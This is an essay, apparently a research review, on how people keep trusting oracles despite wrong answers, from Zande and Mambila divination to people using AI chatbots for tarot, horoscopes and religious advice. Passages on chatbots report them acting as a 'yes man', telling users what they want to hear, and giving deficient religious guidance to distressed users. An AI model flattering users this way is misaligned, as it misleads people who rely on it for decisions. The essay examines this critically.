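Suppose someone is 90% sure that an oracle for yes-or-no questions is reliable. The remaining 10% is the chance that it is worthless and right only half the time, like a coin. A reliable oracle errs 10% of the time if properly consulted. But something spoils 30% of consultations without anyone noticing, and the answer is then right only half the time. The chance that a reliable oracle gives a wrong answer is therefore

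$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.22$$

and for a worthless oracle it is 0.5.

Of 1,000 people in this position who each ask one question, about 900 have a reliable oracle, and 198 of those get a wrong answer. The other 100 have a worthless oracle, and 50 of those get a wrong answer. Of the 248 people with a wrong answer, 198 have a reliable oracle, so each of the 248 should still be 198/248, or 80%, sure that their oracle is reliable. If nothing could spoil a consultation, only 90 of the 900 would get a wrong answer, and each person with a wrong answer should be 90/140, or 64%, sure.

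The effect of further misses is easier to calculate with odds. Trust of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the oracle is reliable. Each miss multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a miss from a reliable oracle divided by the probability of a miss from a worthless one. This ratio is 0.22/0.5 = 0.44, or 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if spoiling is impossible.

| Wrong answers in a row | Trust if 30% of consultations are spoiled | Trust if none are spoiled |
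|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.003 |

After the first wrong answer, the person should mostly blame the consultation. Of the 248 wrong answers, 150 came from spoiled consultations, so the person's estimate of the chance that theirs was spoiled should rise from 30% to 60%.

Long runs of wrong answers are rare, because even a worthless oracle is right half the time. After five right answers and five wrong ones, the average result for a coin, trust would be 0.58. Without the excuse it would be 0.05. A person could therefore consult a coin ten times, reason correctly throughout, and still think its answers are probably better than chance.

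So blame slows the loss of trust but doesn't stop it, unless the believer decides after every wrong answer that something must have spoiled the consultation. Wrong answers then give the believer no information about the oracle, because a spoiled consultation goes wrong equally often with either oracle. If the believer also assumes that every right answer came from a proper consultation, five right answers out of ten raise their trust from 0.90 to above 0.99.

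Gershman uses a simpler formula, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let $h$ be the trust in the oracle before the miss, and $a$ the confidence that the procedure was correct, given that the oracle is reliable. If the miss rules out only the combination of a reliable oracle and a correct procedure, trust afterwards is

$$h' = \frac{1-a}{1-ah}\,h$$

This is lower than $h$ whenever $a$ is above zero and the person was not already certain. With $a = 0.7$, a firm believer's trust falls from 0.90 to 0.73, a loss of about a fifth, while an undecided person's falls from 0.50 to 0.23, a loss of more than half. The believer loses more than in the table because the formula assumes that a reliable oracle never errs when properly consulted. Greater confidence in the procedure makes a wrong answer more damaging. At $a = 0.95$, the believer's trust would fall to 0.31. An oracle with complicated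 rules that people easily break therefore loses less trust after a wrong answer than one that anybody can consult correctly.

### Whether people reason like this

Gershman, Dorfman and other colleagues tested part of this idea in an experiment. Participants played prospectors who chose between two mines, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold or rocks. In one condition they knew that a bandit sometimes replaced a mine's contents with rocks, and in another that a generous tycoon sometimes replaced them with gold. Nobody told them when this happened. As the theory predicts, people learned more from bad outcomes with the tycoon than with the bandit, because the bandit gave them another explanation for finding rocks. But across all conditions they also tended to learn more from good outcomes than bad ones.

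That leaning could be simple wishful thinking. In a study by Eil and Rao that Gershman also describes, people received feedback on how their intelligence and looks compared with those of other participants. They gave good news its proper weight and discounted bad news. Gershman suggests they may have doubted the source. Someone rated unattractive, for example, might decide the judge was harsh. But participants who believed they ranked near the bottom were willing to pay not to find out, which suggests they wanted to avoid painful news. Gershman says many of his examples fit either explanation, and nobody has yet tested his account by measuring people's starting beliefs separately and checking what follows from them.

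People also seem to prefer a hidden cause to chance as an explanation. Gershman cites an experiment by Schulz and Sommerville in which four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something unseen was blocking it. Adults show a similar preference, though some evidence suggests that they can adjust it to the subject. This may help explain why the men at the Zande consultations looked for a witch when the results from two birds contradicted each other. If people expect a real oracle to be right every time, they see a mix of right and wrong answers as a sign of interference.

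If each wrong answer lowers trust a little, decades of wrong answers should have left the Azande with almost none. In *When Rituals Fail* (2025), Hong accepts that each failure slightly reduces a person's confidence, but argues that these private doubts don't add up across a society. People forget failures or keep quiet about them. They may also doubt but think everybody else believes, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The design of many rituals also protects them. In an earlier version of the paper, Hong says that the accumulated excuses make a system of belief more elaborate but rarely displace its core.

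This is a theory, and it includes no estimate of how much one failure lowers trust. In his book on divination, Hong asks whether belief collapses after a certain number of failures, and finds the evidence mixed. He also notes that clients most often blame the individual diviner. They can then take their next question to another diviner and still mostly trust divination.

### Hearing mostly about the successes

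Suppose an oracle's true accuracy is $p$, and people pass on every hit but pass on a miss only with probability $q$. The accuracy in the stories they tell is then

$$\frac{p}{p+q(1-p)}$$

For a worthless oracle with $p = 0.5$, and people who mention one miss in four, this comes to 0.8. Out of 200 predictions, 100 would be hits and 100 misses. People would tell all the hits and 25 of the misses, so 100 of the 125 stories would be about successes. The reliable oracle in the earlier example is right in 78% of consultations, so anyone who takes the stories at face value will find it very hard to tell the two apart.

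Such stories can more than undo the doubt from seeing failures. If the worthless oracle gave four right answers and four wrong ones, someone who saw all eight, and allowed for spoiled consultations as before, would see their trust fall from 0.90 to 0.67. Someone who heard about the four successes and only one of the failures would see it rise to 0.96.

A listener who knew how selectively people talk could correct for it. If people reported the reliable oracle just as selectively, 93% of the stories about it would be successes, so hearing only 80% successes would be a bad sign. But the listener would have to know roughly how many failures went unmentioned, which they can't learn from the stories they hear.

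Predictions of a baby's sex are a good way to measure this bias, because guesses would be right about half the time. In *The Psychology and Social Dynamics of Fetal Sex Prognostication in China* (2023), Hong and Zinin ran keyword searches on oracle bone inscriptions from the late Shang dynasty, more than 3,000 years ago, as well as official dynastic histories, two Song dynasty encyclopedias, and local gazetteers. They found 114 cases with a recorded outcome. Outside the oracle bones, more than half the predictions came from dreams. The texts recorded over 90% of all the predictions as correct.

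If the true rate was 50%, writers would have had to omit about 89% of the failures, or rewrite about 80% of them as successes, to reach 90%. They could also have invented successes. In one story from the *Book of the Later Han*, a diviner correctly foretells that an unborn child will be a boy, will govern the region, and will die on a particular terrace. Hong and Zinin think writers probably made up such stories to convey ideas such as fate or the will of Heaven, and they acknowledge that nobody compiled these books to measure accuracy. The 90% is therefore the success rate that readers came across, which is the relevant figure for their trust, but we can't infer from it how often people suppressed a real failure.

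The bias does not depend on writing. Hong did fieldwork among the Nuosu, farmers in southwest China, few of whom can read. When he asked them to recall predictions of a baby's sex, about 90% of the cases they remembered were successes. Some knew they remembered successes better, but they rarely allowed for this when judging what others told them.

Even contradictory rules could earn a good reputation. According to the ancient *Classic of Poetry*, dreaming of a snake means a daughter. An eighteenth-century gazetteer of Xianning county reports that a local diviner took it to mean a son and was right eight or nine times out of ten. A reader who knew only one of these rules could easily have found it convincing.

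Some Chinese scholars saw the problem centuries ago. In the twelfth century, Lü Zuqian pointed out that an ancient chronicle full of impressive divinations recorded only tens of the tens of thousands that people of the period must have made, and that the failures would not have been passed down. Hong and Zinin found that most sceptics instead attacked the theory behind a method and did not question its record of successes.

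Medical treatments are a modern comparison because clinical trials measure how well they work. Hong and Zinin report that the psychologist Mícheál de Barra found that online reviews of medical products mention fewer bad outcomes than would be expected from trials of the same products. The gap was large enough to bias people's decisions. People whose treatment failed may be less likely to write a review.

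Hong and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a mathematical model of how this affects a population. In the model, people do not expect a method to work every time. Each person estimates how often it works and revises that estimate using personal experience and other people's reports. The results depend heavily on the balance between reported successes and reported failures. Suppose a woman has seen a method succeed in 5 of 10 cases and has heard 30 stories, 27 of them successes. If she gives every case equal weight, she will put its accuracy at 32 out of 40, or 80%, even though it did no better than chance in the cases she saw. In Hong's account, people also treat other people's use of a method as evidence that it works, because they reasonably assume that nobody would bother with something useless.

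Even an accurate record helps only people who know how often a guess would be right by chance. In *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgements*, Hong and Henrich (2026) studied 1,387 people in China and the United States. Many underestimated how often a random guesser would be right about a baby's sex. Even those who estimated this correctly often failed to compare the expert's record with it. Many Nuosu people with little schooling judged a diviner who was right half the time to be mediocre to good.

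This mistake can reverse the effect of the evidence. In the earlier example, five right answers out of ten lowered trust from 0.90 to 0.58, because the person knew that a worthless oracle would be right half the time. If they thought a worthless oracle would be right only one time in five, the same ten answers would raise their trust to 0.93.

### Whether failure can strengthen belief

Both explanations so far assume that a wrong answer weakens belief, at least in the person who notices it. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a famous study by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, claimed the opposite. It described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a great flood would strike on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first.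 The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group under cover and waited with its members.

Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning Martin announced that, according to a new message, God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had shunned publicity now sought it and believed more firmly than before. The book attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. In this account, people who had given up a great deal for a prophecy, and who had fellow believers around them, would relieve the discomfort by trying to convince others.

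Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, checked this account against newly unsealed archives and concluded that its central claims were false and that its authors knew it. The group had tried to win converts well before December. Charles Laughead, a physician and leading member, had sent press releases in August and September and lost his job at a university health centre after trying to convert student patients. When the flood did not come, Martin recanted, the group dissolved, and its members soon gave up the prophecy. The researchers had also fabricated psychic messages, and Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events.

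Later studies of other groups had already failed to find the same effect. Hardyck and Braden studied a Pentecostal group in 1962 and found no lasting increase in conviction or recruiting after the apocalypse it predicted didn't happen. Balch and colleagues found in 1983 that a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less convinced. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions hurt recruitment, although the movement survived.

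Influential reviews nevertheless concluded that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly objects that researchers find surviving groups more easily than defunct ones. One review gave five examples of survival, but two of those groups had fallen apart at once, a third had lost many members, and nobody can verify what became of a fourth. This scholarship had a reporting bias much like the one in the Chinese chronicles.

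Kelly's findings remove the best-known evidence that a failed prediction makes people believe more, but they do not refute the general theory of cognitive dissonance, which a large body of laboratory research supports. Some people can still stay committed after a prediction fails. The Millerites, an American religious movement, expected the world to end on a particular date in 1844. When it did not, many members left, but some reinterpreted the prophecy and later formed the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

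Surveys of the general public also show belief falling. One study of the supposed Mayan prophecy that the world would end on December 21, 2012 found that nearly half the sample endorsed it beforehand and a little over 10% still did afterwards. Sakakibara and Ozono (2026), who cite that study in *When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan*, studied a rumour, started by a Japanese comic artist's dream, that disaster would strike on July 5, 2025. They surveyed the same 318 adults on July 3 and again on July 10, by which time nothing had happened.

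On July 3, belief averaged 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 7. A week later, people recalled it as 1.89. They also remembered having been less anxious and having stockpiled less than they had reported at the time. Some may have forgotten and others may have been embarrassed, but we can't tell which from the survey. Either way, the failed prophecy is less of a warning to people who think they never believed it, because they don't think they made a mistake.

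Those who had believed more strongly also became willing to accept a disaster somewhat further from July 5 as a fulfilment, while people with low belief did not change. The shift was small, about a sixth of a step on a five-step scale from "on the day itself" to "within a few years". Nobody loosened the requirements for the number of deaths or the location, perhaps because the date was the only part of the prophecy that most people knew precisely. Only five of the 318 scored above the midpoint for belief, so these results describe people with a lingering suspicion better than they describe committed believers.

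People can stop believing a prediction but keep the outlook that made it plausible. Some of Martin's followers left her group but stayed among believers in flying saucers. Sakakibara and Ozono also mention a hoax message about an imminent earthquake in Ghana. Many people who learned the message was false were still willing to believe future earthquake predictions from any source.

### When an excuse is reasonable

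Astronomers twice defended Newton's theory of gravity against conflicting observations by proposing an unseen planet. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams proposed one to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found the planet, Neptune, the following year. Le Verrier later proposed another, Vulcan, to explain the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it does not exist.

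Gershman judges an excuse only by how probable it was beforehand and how well it predicts what happened. This is correct but hard to apply to an oracle, because people who believe in witches will disagree with everyone else about how probable witchcraft is. A more practical standard is that an excuse for a wrong answer is reasonable if people stated it beforehand, if they can check it separately, and if it would also be a reason to discount right answers.

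An excuse stated in advance can explain away only so much. In the worked example, the person accepted from the start that 30% of consultations were spoiled, and their trust still fell with every wrong answer. An excuse invented after each failure has no such limit. Astronomers proposed Neptune only after they had seen the irregularities, but the proposal was still justified because they could look for the planet with a telescope. A good independent check can therefore make up for proposing an explanation after the fact.

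A check also shows whether to blame the oracle or the consultation. Without one, a single miss lowers trust from 0.90 to 0.80. If the check establishes that the consultation was sound, trust should fall to 0.64. If it establishes that something spoiled the consultation, the answer is no evidence against the oracle and trust should stay at 0.90. The Azande usually could not check whether a broken taboo had spoiled the poison, because nobody could trace everyone who had handled a packet. The check must also be careful, as the mistaken sightings of the supposed planet Vulcan show.

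People most easily forget that a consultation can also be spoiled when the answer is right, in which case the right answer is only luck. The believer whose trust rose above 0.99 on a record no better than a coin's made this mistake. Gershman describes studies by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich and colleagues in which people were more willing to dismiss a result as a fluke if it had gone against them.

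Suppose a chatbot's Bazi reading turns out wrong, and the user blames the birth hour they entered. Bazi has always required the hour, so this excuse existed before the reading, and a birth record may show whether the hour was wrong. If it was, the user should also disregard whatever the reading got right, including the remark about their mother that impressed them.

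## How an answer comes to fit the person who asked

People need to excuse an oracle's wrong answer only if they notice it was wrong. Often they don't, because they have already interpreted the answer to fit their situation. In an experiment published in 1962, the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel showed that people can do this even when the answers have nothing to do with the questions.

### Making sense of random answers

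Garfinkel recruited ten undergraduates for what he presented as a new way of giving personal advice. Each student described a problem over an intercom to a supposed counsellor, then asked a series of yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student recorded some thoughts about it. The counsellor was an experimenter who read every student the same list of yeses and noes, in a random order that Garfinkel had fixed beforehand.

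In *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers*, Zeitlyn reproduces part of a session in which a Jewish student asked whether he should go on dating a girl who was not Jewish, which his family disliked. The answer was no, which surprised him a little because he didn't think there was much animosity between him and his father. But he reasoned that perhaps worse feeling would develop, or perhaps it was "easier for an outsider to see certain things". He then asked whether he should talk to his father again, and the answer was yes. The two random answers gave him the beginnings of a plan, but he thought of all the reasons for it himself.

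When a later answer clashed with an earlier one, students decided that the counsellor had since learned more, had changed his mind or didn't know enough about the problem. Or they blamed their own wording and asked again. If an answer was unsatisfying, they were willing to wait for later ones before deciding what it meant.

Two answers that seemed to conflict did shake one student. He was studying physics and asked whether he should change subjects. The counsellor said no. Eight questions later he asked whether he would get a degree, and the counsellor said no again. "What should I do?" he said, and then, "Are you still there?" The answers are compatible, since he could stay in physics and fail. They conflict only if one assumes that a sensible adviser would tell a student who is bound to fail physics to try something else. Zeitlyn thinks the student took the second no as a sign that he was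 asking the wrong question, although the rules allowed the counsellor to say only yes or no.

Some students wondered whether the answers were random, but they did not test the idea, and they stopped worrying when the answers made good sense. They could easily have tested it by asking a question and later asking its opposite, as the Azande did with their second bird. The students who became suspicious no longer wanted to continue.

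Garfinkel quoted two sessions in full and summarized the rest in general terms, so we don't know how many students found the advice convincing. He also tried only one list of answers. Still, the same answers made sense to students with different problems, so the students must have supplied most of the meaning themselves.

### When a spider contradicts itself

Zeitlyn, an anthropologist, used these findings to explain a form of divination he had studied among the Mambila, who live on both sides of the Nigeria-Cameroon border. The diviner covers a spider's burrow with an upturned pot, puts a stick and a stone near the hole and lays marked leaves over it. He asks a question with two possible answers, one for the stick and one for the stone, and taps the pot. The spider comes out and moves the leaves, and the diviner reads the answer from their new position. This takes about twenty minutes, so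 diviners often question several spiders at once. They can put the same question to two spiders as a check.

In January 1987 Zeitlyn recorded a six-hour session about a child with malaria. Her father, Wong, and an expert diviner called Bi asked 42 questions. They mainly wanted to know whether witchcraft had caused the illness and whether a ritual oath, *sua*, would be enough to protect her. Those who take the oath swear not to cause illness, and it threatens death to anyone else who intends harm.

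One answer favoured the oath, but according to the next, it would not end the trouble. The men concluded that witchcraft was involved and asked whether the witch was a man or a woman. The answer was a woman, which agreed with earlier answers about problems among the women of Wong's household. Wong's wife had a long-running quarrel with a kinswoman over the use of a field. The men assumed that the answers referred to these two women and did not ask the spiders to confirm it. Because people often take the *sua* oath in land disputes, it now seemed appropriate again.

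The men also considered whether someone had buried harmful substances that would keep working after the oath. Another answer against the oath made this seem more likely, but the last two answers were that the oath would be enough. From then on the men ignored the contradictions.

Zeitlyn compares this to ordinary conversation. If one person asks "Shall we go to the pub?" and the other replies "Have you looked in your diary?", the second person is rejecting the question and pointing out something the first has overlooked. Wong and Bi treated contradictory answers in the same way, which led them to think of buried witchcraft, a possibility they had not considered. The Azande made excuses for answers they had already recognised as failures, whereas the Mambila could find a contradiction informative before anyone thought of it as a failure.

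The diviners reasoned carefully and believed in what they were doing, so he rejects the cynical view that they keep asking until they get the result they want. But careful reasoning can't make up for uninformative answers. Of the five answers about the oath, three favoured it and two opposed it, which is about what you would expect from tossing a coin. If a spider's answers are random and a diviner repeats a question until two answers in a row agree, he will get a matching pair within four questions seven times out of eight.

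Clients can also avoid an unwelcome answer by not asking the question. A senior Mambila diviner told Zeitlyn that one does not ask whether a sick person will die (*Divination and Ontologies*, 2021). He believed that divination does not lie, so a yes would make the death certain, but the person might still recover if nobody asked.

Garfinkel's students had to work out for themselves how two conflicting answers could both be right. Someone who gets conflicting tarot readings from ChatGPT can ask it how they fit together and get an explanation in seconds. Contradictions therefore probably trouble chatbot users even less than they troubled the students, though this is a prediction from how the models work and has not been measured.

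### Descriptions that fit anyone, and text that fits one person

In 1948 the American psychologist Bertram Forer gave a personality test to the 39 students in his introductory class and promised each of them an individual assessment. They all received the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book sold at a newsstand. One was that the student tended to be self-critical. Another was that the student was sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved, which is true of nearly everybody. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students gave the description an average rating of about 4.3 for how well it captured their personality.

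Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. People tend to accept a general description that fits almost anyone as a precise description of themselves. The statements probably were true of the students, but the students were wrong to take this as a sign that the test worked. If 90% of people are self-critical, a worthless test that describes everyone as self-critical will be right 90% of the time, and even a perfect test could do only slightly better. The likelihood ratio for a correct answer is therefore at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Someone who thought the test equally likely to be good or worthless should raise their estimate that it is good from 50% to at most 53%.

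A language model can produce vague statements like these too, but it can also use what the user has typed. *Spiritual Chatbots in Uncertain Times*, an essay based partly on fieldwork at a company that makes spiritual chatbots, describes users who enter their birth charts and ask for personal advice. It argues that chatbots reflect users' traits, anxieties and desires back at them, and compares this to the skill of professional tarot readers and psychics in reading people.

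Suppose a woman gives a chatbot her date of birth and mentions that her boyfriend stopped calling after she took a job in another city. A horoscope about love strained by distance and ambition will fit her closely because it draws on her own message. The Barnum effect, in which people accept descriptions vague enough to fit almost anyone, can't explain the fit, since this horoscope wouldn't describe most people. The model would have generated something similar for any date of birth, so the horoscope's accuracy is no evidence that the stars had anything to do with it. She could check this by entering the same story with a stranger's date of birth.

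People who consult human diviners often guard against this problem. Zeitlyn quotes the anthropologist Walter van Beek, who found that clients withheld information to test a diviner and limit his influence. According to the anthropologist Suzette Heald, the Gisu of Uganda preferred distant diviners who didn't know their case, and required three independent diviners to agree before identifying anyone as a witch. If three diviners each chose at random among five suspects, they would all name the same person only 4% of the time.

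The Nankani of northern Ghana sometimes go further. A client sends a relative to a distant diviner with two sticks that stand for two options, without telling either person which is which. Researchers take much the same precaution when they hide from doctors and patients who is getting the real drug, but the Nankani do it to stop spirit children from interfering with the result.

Someone who consults a chatbot, by contrast, usually explains the situation in detail. Three separate chats with the same model are also a poor substitute for three independent diviners if the user types the same story each time, or if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. One tarot reader who uses ChatGPT described it as drawing on "a more cumulative energy that you've sort of left behind". This description fits a chatbot's memory if "energy" means information from earlier conversations.

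### What tarot readers do when a reading doesn't feel right

That reader was one of the 12 people interviewed for *Interpretive Cultures*, all of whom practise tarot and use AI for it. In tarot, a person shuffles a deck of 78 picture cards, draws some and works out how their traditional meanings relate to the question. Readers judge an interpretation by whether it "resonates", meaning roughly that it feels true and important to them.

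The woman who asks ChatGPT for three interpretations does so because she suspects that its first one may have been chosen to make a tidy story. Sometimes another gives her an insight that she would not have reached on her own. But asking for more interpretations also makes a good fit more likely, whatever the cards are. If each interpretation has a 40% chance of feeling right, the chance that at least one of three will is

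$$1-(1-0.4)^3 = 0.78$$

The same reader could draw different cards, ask for three interpretations and still have a 78% chance of finding one that fits. This matters little to someone who uses tarot to reflect on their life, but more to someone who takes the fit as a sign that the cards knew something.

Another participant finds ChatGPT "a little bit of a yes man", so they ask it what they might be overlooking. A third treats the model's mistakes as possible signs, and said that a hallucination (something the model makes up) during a tarot session could be part of the reading, "just like a card falling out of the deck". For anyone who thinks this way, a factual error by the model need not count against the reading.

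Several participants interpreted the cards themselves before looking at the AI's version, which makes it easier to see what the AI has added. One said that asking the AI first would mean missing the experience of intuiting the answer. The more experienced readers often worried that relying on AI would weaken their intuition, while the newer ones were mostly enthusiastic.

These 12 people are probably more reflective than most. They know how to read cards, many of them enjoy interpreting them, and they were willing to discuss a practice that much of the tarot world dislikes. When the researchers asked moderators of online communities for permission to advertise the study, 77% of the requests got no reply, and 70% of the replies were refusals. Someone who can't read the cards and just wants to know what they mean has fewer ways to notice a poor interpretation.

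### Why people credit the source

People may reject an answer that fits their situation if they suspect the speaker's motives. Boyer (2020), in *Why divination?*, argues that divination avoids this problem through "ostensive detachment", a demonstration that the diviner is not the author of the answer. If a neighbour accuses your aunt of witchcraft, you will ask what the neighbour has against her. But if a chicken dies during a Zande consultation, nobody present seems to have chosen the verdict, so people have less reason to suspect that it serves someone's interests. Boyer thinks this is especially valuable when a diagnosis will seriously harm somebody, because most of those involved can accept the verdict without taking sides against each other.

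The Kantu' of Borneo, for example, look for omens in the behaviour of wild birds, which no one can control. Zeitlyn extends the idea from diviners to their clients. A man who acts on an oracle's answer can tell others that the decision wasn't his and he was "just following orders". The same excuse could help a chatbot user who wants to end a relationship without feeling responsible for it.

A language model can appear to have this kind of detachment. Five of the 12 tarot readers said AI could give an "objective" account because it doesn't share their biases and has no stake in the matter. One preferred it to friends, who "know me" and would be nicer. The model indeed has no quarrel with the user's aunt, and it doesn't need the user to like it in the way a friend might.

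But the answer can still follow the asker's hopes because of how the question is worded and because of preference training, whose influence the user can't see. Another of the tarot readers said that AI "is designed to tell me exactly what I want to hear", but still used it as an outside perspective.

Some participants restored part of the detachment by having ChatGPT draw cards with a random-number function in the programming language Python. The function makes the choice of card independent of the user's hopes, but the model still generates the interpretation from the card and everything the user has written. In older forms of divination, people could see where the random event ended and the diviner's interpretation began. When a chatbot draws the card and interprets it, the user receives both in one text, and so may think the interpretation is as impartial as the draw. This follows from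 Boyer's theory, but he developed it to explain human diviners, and finding out whether chatbot users think this way would take an experiment.

### Whether the AI label changes what people ask

Cheng and colleagues tested a related question in an experiment whose plan they published before collecting the data. They asked 520 Americans to discuss a personal decision they were unsure about with a partner labelled either as AI or as another participant. In both cases the partner was a language model. For the "human" version, the researchers instructed the model to play a person and added realistic delays.

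Of those who thought they were talking to an AI, 65.4% sent at least one oracle-style message, compared with 51.2% of those who thought they were talking to a human. Such messages made up 20.0% of what people wrote to the partner labelled AI and 11.1% of what they wrote to the partner labelled human. Requests for a decision accounted for most of the difference.

The label may explain only part of the gap, because the two partners also behaved differently. For example, a model playing a fellow participant might talk about its own doubts, which could lead people to ask it for fewer verdicts. To reduce this effect, the researchers separately analyzed each participant's second message, which followed a single reply. The gap remained, at 16.9% against 7.9%, but even one reply could have influenced it. A cleaner test would have given both groups identical replies under different labels.

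About half the participants with a human partner asked this stranger from the internet what to think or do, though they may not have given the verdict much weight. Among those with the AI partner, people who had described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to send an oracle-style message. So some people may not be looking for the cold, impartial machine that Boyer's theory alone might suggest.

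### Belief in AI predictions and belief in astrology

In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) looked at belief more directly. They had 238 people fill in sham astrology and personality assessments and play a simulated investment game. The participants then rated fictitious predictions about their future investing that supposedly came from an AI, astrology and personality psychology. A random half received favourable predictions, and the rest received unfavourable ones.

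People who found the astrological predictions believable also tended to believe the AI ones. For each extra point they gave astrology on a seven-point scale, they gave AI about 0.3 points more, after allowing for their ratings of the personality predictions and many other differences between people. People with fairly strong paranormal beliefs (one standard deviation above average) also rated the validity of the AI prediction about 0.4 points higher than people with average beliefs did.

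This may mean that people treat AI as a new kind of magic, or only that some people give high ratings to whatever they are shown. The second explanation can't fully explain the result, because a favourable attitude to AI raised the ratings of AI predictions much more than those of astrological ones. Still, a correlation among ratings that the same people gave in one sitting is weak evidence that the beliefs have a common cause. The researchers also found no clear sign that analytical thinkers were more sceptical of any of the predictions.

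The evidence for the effect of good news is stronger, because people were randomly assigned to receive favourable or unfavourable predictions. They rated unfavourable predictions 1.2 points less valid than favourable ones, and the gap was similar whether the prediction was attributed to AI, astrology or personality psychology. That is a large difference on a seven-point scale, given that neither kind of prediction had any basis. On average, people rated the AI prediction about 0.7 points more valid than the astrological one, and about as valid as the one from personality psychology. The AI label therefore added some credibility compared with astrology, but less than a favourable prediction did.

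### Religious chatbots

Some companies now offer chatbots that speak in the name of a god or prophet. *The new artificial intelligence gospel*, an article from North-West University in South Africa, reports that one service, Text with Jesus, charges $50 a year and that another, Ask Jesus, claims to have gained 30,000 active users within three days. People often ask these services about God's will or right conduct, and no later event will show that the answers were wrong.

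*Deus ex machina* (Keane and Shapiro, 2023) calls these programs "godbots" and connects their appeal to divination. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at a particular answer. It has no body, seems to know everything, and answers difficult questions with confidence. People have long attributed such qualities to gods. On the Indonesian island of Sumba, traditionalists turn to divination for troubling moral and political questions and do not try to explain how it works, which Keane and Shapiro think is part of its power.

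They warn that users may hand over moral decisions they ought to make themselves, and that whoever controls the chatbot can present their own views as a god's. Some apps that answer as the Hindu god Krishna had already advised killing unbelievers and supporting India's ruling party. They argue that an AI's answer, like a diviner's, only seems independent of its makers.

The comparison is useful, but a mysterious mechanism can't be enough to make people see something as divine. Most people don't understand how a computer produces a weather forecast, but they treat the forecast as a fallible tool because they have seen forecasts turn out wrong. A religious chatbot's answers are never tested that way. Keane and Shapiro's complaint that chatbots don't reveal sources or link to alternatives is also partly out of date, since many now do both.

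Some answers can't be checked against an outcome, so people must judge them by how they read or ask someone who knows the subject. In 2025 Sabriya Alam, Marwa Abdulhai and Niloufar Salehi compared these two ways of judging answers about Islam. According to *Blind Faith?*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, Muslim users said they distrusted AI for religious guidance, yet overwhelmingly preferred its answers to those of scholars when they didn't know which was which. Experts found significant deficiencies in the AI answers. Cheng and colleagues also cite the study as a case of people preferring AI advice that experts considered worse.

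Because the users did not know who had written each answer, the prestige of AI can't explain their preference. If they had recognised the AI answers, their stated distrust would, if anything, have made them like those answers less. They must have liked something in the text itself, perhaps its clarity or warmth. This suggests a different source of appeal from the one in the label experiment, and a chatbot that people know to be AI could benefit from both.

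A follow-up suggests that the quality of the answers depends on who is asking. In *Context-Dependent Alignment Failures in AI-Generated Religious Guidance*, Alam, Abdulhai and colleagues combined users' ratings with expert review and varied the wording of the questions. They found systematic problems in vulnerable contexts, such as questions from people in emotional distress, who may be the least inclined to look for a second opinion.

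Believers can check some parts of a religious answer, such as whether a quoted verse exists and means what the chatbot claims. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* used an automated grader to verify citations in chatbots' answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best of three systems, with 3.4 out of 5 for citations and 3.9 for accuracy, while the lowest scorer, Fanar, got 1.8 for citations. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may do better. But even perfect quotation doesn't show that a verse applies to the user's marriage.

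### Whether an answer has to be right to be useful

Cheng and colleagues also set out a more favourable view of the fit between an answer and the asker, which this section has so far treated as a source of error. On this view, the benefit of an oracle comes from putting the question into words and noticing how one feels about an ambiguous answer. They cite research in which people's emotional reactions to a coin toss reflected what they had preferred beforehand. Someone who can't choose between two jobs may toss a coin, feel disappointed by the result and realise that they wanted the other job, even though the toss gave them no information about either one.

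Chatbots can be useful in this way too. Cheng and colleagues mention a study of an AI system that drew conclusions about its users. The users found that it prompted them to reflect on themselves whether or not the conclusions were accurate. One of the 12 tarot readers asked ChatGPT for journal prompts to explore the themes of a reading, and found that this deepened the reading.

A coin toss helps people decide partly because nobody thinks there are reasons behind the result. A person who dislikes the result feels free to ignore it. A model usually gives reasons, often good ones, so a user who is disappointed by its answer may conclude that the model is right and that they should get over their disappointment. If the model gives the answer the user was hoping for, the reasons can make a mere wish look like a considered judgement. An answer that presents several possibilities without choosing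 one is closer to a coin toss, because the user still has to decide.

The benefit also depends on the question. Someone who asks "Should I take the job?" makes progress by discovering what they want, because that is part of the answer. If they ask "Is she upset with me?", their relief or dismay at the reply reveals what they were hoping or fearing, but not how she feels.

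## What users do when a model's reading turns out wrong

Most of the evidence on how people react to a chatbot's wrong reading comes from three Chinese studies of AI fortune-telling, all from 2026. As with older oracles, some users blamed the procedure or took the question elsewhere. But users also asked the same question twice, got two different answers, and said publicly that the chatbot didn't work, which the Azande rarely did with their oracles.

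### Three studies from China

Li and colleagues searched Xiaohongshu for posts about DeepSeek and *xuanxue*, a loose term for mystical practices. Users prefer this term because the site's filters often flag plainer words such as "fortune-telling". Li and colleagues collected posts and comments up to April 10, 2025. They checked a DeepSeek model's ratings against those of two human coders on 224 comments, then used the model to rate how much belief each post or comment expressed. They also interviewed 26 users and 6 professional diviners.

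Of the 23,572 posts and comments, 42.8% expressed belief in the readings and 17.8% expressed disbelief. The rest were neutral or unclear, often because the thread had changed subject. Of those that took a side, about 71% expressed belief. The disbelief figure probably includes some comments by human fortune-tellers advertising their own services.

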